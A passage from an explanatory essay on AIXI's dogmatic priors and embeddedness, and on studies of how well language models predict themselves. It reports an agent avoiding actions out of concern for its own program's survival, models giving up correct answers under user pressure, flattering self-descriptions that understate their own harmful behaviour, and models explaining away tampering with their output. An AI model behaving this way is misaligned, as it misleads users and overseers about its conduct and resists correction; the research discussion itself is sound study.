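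$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where *ε* is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because it gives some weight to every environment in AIXI's class. While the agent follows the routine, *ν* and *ξ* give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The probability of the trap stays at 1/(1 + *ε*).

Suppose the routine is to press a left-hand button that gives a reward of 0.2 per press, while a right-hand button would give 1. With *ε* = 0.1, the agent assigns the trap a probability of 91 per cent. It therefore expects at most 0.09 per step from the right-hand button, so it keeps pressing the left. After a million presses, the probability of the trap is still 91 per cent. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and prove that the agent will stick to the routine as long as the routine's expected value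 under the ordinary mixture is above *ε*.

They also construct a prior under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed, finite lifetime. Under every hypothesis in this prior, random bits scramble the agent's actions, so the agent expects its choices to make no difference.

A Solomonoff predictor eventually recovers from a poor choice of programming language, because its beliefs don't affect the data it receives. AIXI, by contrast, learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but may never learn the results of those it avoids. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to other classes of environment by pairing each environment with a much more probable one that is the same except that it punishes deviation.

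A single reward after pressing the right-hand button would refute the agent's belief in the trap, but the agent never collects that evidence. This makes a dogmatic prior different from a delusion in the psychiatric sense, which *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a belief held with extraordinary certainty that resists contrary evidence.

Leike and Hutter designed the prior to cause trouble, and their theorem doesn't show that a natural choice of programming language would give a trap world so much weight. But Ring and Orseau describe a similar case for an agent that wants to preserve its own program. If the agent comes to think that a certain action would probably delete its program for one step, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

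Forcing the agent to explore solves the problem in theory. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that some methods, including posterior sampling, guarantee that an agent's policy eventually becomes optimal. They also warn that random exploration may disable the agent. The guarantee would still hold, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

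### Could training have a similar effect?

Nobody has shown that pretraining gives a language model a dogmatic prior, so what follows is conjecture. Suppose every text about a procedure warns that it is fatal, and nobody has ever tried it. The text is consistent both with the procedure being fatal and with people only thinking it is, and a model that avoids the procedure won't get the evidence to settle the question. But people have ignored most warnings and written about the result. A language model can learn from those people's experience, while AIXI in the button example has only its own.

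Penalties during reinforcement learning seem a more likely cause. If a faulty grader punishes a good action a few times, training makes the action rarer. At a probability of one in a million, the action has only about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in the next 100,000 attempts, so training may never reward it, even after the grader is fixed. A KL penalty would help if the base model often takes the action, because abandoning the action would increase the penalty, but it would help little if the base model rarely takes it.

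Çağatan and Zhao observed something close to this when they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to cross an island. The models lost 1 point for each step and received a large reward for reaching the goal, and walking into the water ended the attempt. Wandering for a long time lost more points than drowning early, so training reinforced walking into the water. The smaller models rarely found the goal, which would have earned them far more. In one of three training runs, the largest model came close to the maximum score. Crediting individual steps more precisely didn't help, since the models produced almost no successful attempts to credit.

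These models did not start with a belief that the goal was dangerous, and the researchers think they mistook the water for the goal. Like the dogmatic agent, they behaved in a way that kept them from seeing the evidence that would have corrected them. Their error is easier to fix, because a developer can add records of successful crossings to the training data. A user can also put contrary evidence in a deployed model's prompt, though a model that had learned a habit might not act on it.

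### Why AIXI leaves itself out

Another gridworld from Leike and colleagues contains a flask of whisky on the way to some gold. Drinking the whisky earns 5 points but makes the agent move at random 90 per cent of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Some learning algorithms value each state by the best policy that could follow it. They value the state after drinking as if the agent would still walk straight to the gold, so the agent drinks.

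AIXI makes the same assumption, because it plans as if it will make every later choice with its faculties intact. If the whisky scrambled AIXI's movements after it had chosen them, AIXI could learn that as a fact about the world, but it can't represent a change in how it chooses.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't live inside the game. AIXI's hypotheses exclude AIXI itself for two reasons. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and predicts only what the agent perceives, so none explains where the actions come from. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment in its class, so none of those environments could contain an exact copy of it.

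The most direct repair is to predict actions and percepts together, with one universal mixture over the whole history. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter examined that assumption by studying the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. They prove that even in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, the mixture's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1 for some sequences of actions. These actions are so complicated that they interfere with learning the rule.

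This result is weaker than a proof that joint AIXI fails, because an adversary chose the actions and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them itself. The problem also disappears in deterministic environments if the mixture's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open for environments that involve chance.

### Agents that include themselves

A more elaborate repair gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, even when those programs consult the oracle too. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. With the oracle, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because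 a computer could approximate it in the limit. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves its own program. A related design, Self-AIXI, is also uncertain about its own policy, but it keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment.

Meulemans and colleagues remove that separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts. They use a reflective oracle to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. Under that condition, the agent's predictions converge on the truth even when the universe contains other agents that are learning about this one.

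Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *q*, its expected score is 3*q* for cooperating and 5 − 4*q* for defecting, so it cooperates when *q* is above 5/7. An agent that treats its choice as a free intervention always defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does.

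Here the link holds for the agent itself, because a copy running the same program will tend to choose as the agent does. This is therefore not the stock trader's mistake, although it looks similar.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the embedded design can make dogmatic beliefs worse. The agent may treat merely departing from its routine as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. They also note that real systems can't consult the oracle, that a practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and that nobody knows how gracefully the guarantees degrade.

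### How well do language models predict themselves?

A language model starts out with more information about its own situation than AIXI has, because its training text describes computers, neural networks and companies that retrain them. But text written before the model existed can only describe machines like it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that foundation models, the large pretrained models behind today's AI agents, predict both actions and observations, as their agent does.

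Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know more than that. They measured how often 12 models did things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, across different situations. They then asked for predictions and calculated their rank correlation with each model's behaviour, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

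| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

The models' answers contained some information about how AI assistants behave, but asking about "you" added none and made the answers more flattering. When given only a description, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. Newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without brief reasoning, showed no clear improvement in describing themselves, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small one.

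Other experiments found that models can predict their own responses better than other models can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict their own responses, and each did better than another model trained to predict the same responses. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without such training. They asked models, for example, what the fifth word of their response would be, and had them answer without reasoning first. The models usually predicted themselves better than other models did.

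Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to the choices it eventually made than its immediate answers were. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has access to its own later behaviour, but the question may just have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B fits the second explanation, since asking for a prediction spread that model's attention more widely over the prompt.

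The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. The computation that produces a response may already contain information about the response's fifth word. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation stores how often a model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, but adds that the earlier studies don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

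Models are also poor at recognising interference with their output. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered answers while 19 models were writing them. The text after the change was more surprising to every model, yet almost none reported tampering. When they mentioned the oddity, they attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo or a joke. An agent that makes this mistake could have trouble noticing falsified observations.

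Training can improve self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took models that answered without reasoning and trained them to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one example of such an edit, renaming two variables in a short program reduced Gemma-3-27B's misreadings from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30. The trained models' predictions also improved on new kinds of prompt, though Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection.

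Blandfort and Pawar found a problem with this remedy. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the models' descriptions of themselves were partly out of date. A reflective oracle avoids this by definition, because its answers already account for how agents will react to them. A developer would have to measure the new behaviour and train again, with no guarantee that the behaviour would stop changing.

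These errors could matter for planning, although none of the studies tested this. A model that plans a long task has to forecast its own later choices, as in the three-card game. If it bases that forecast on a flattering picture of a typical AI assistant, it may choose a plan that works only if it resists a temptation it will later give in to.
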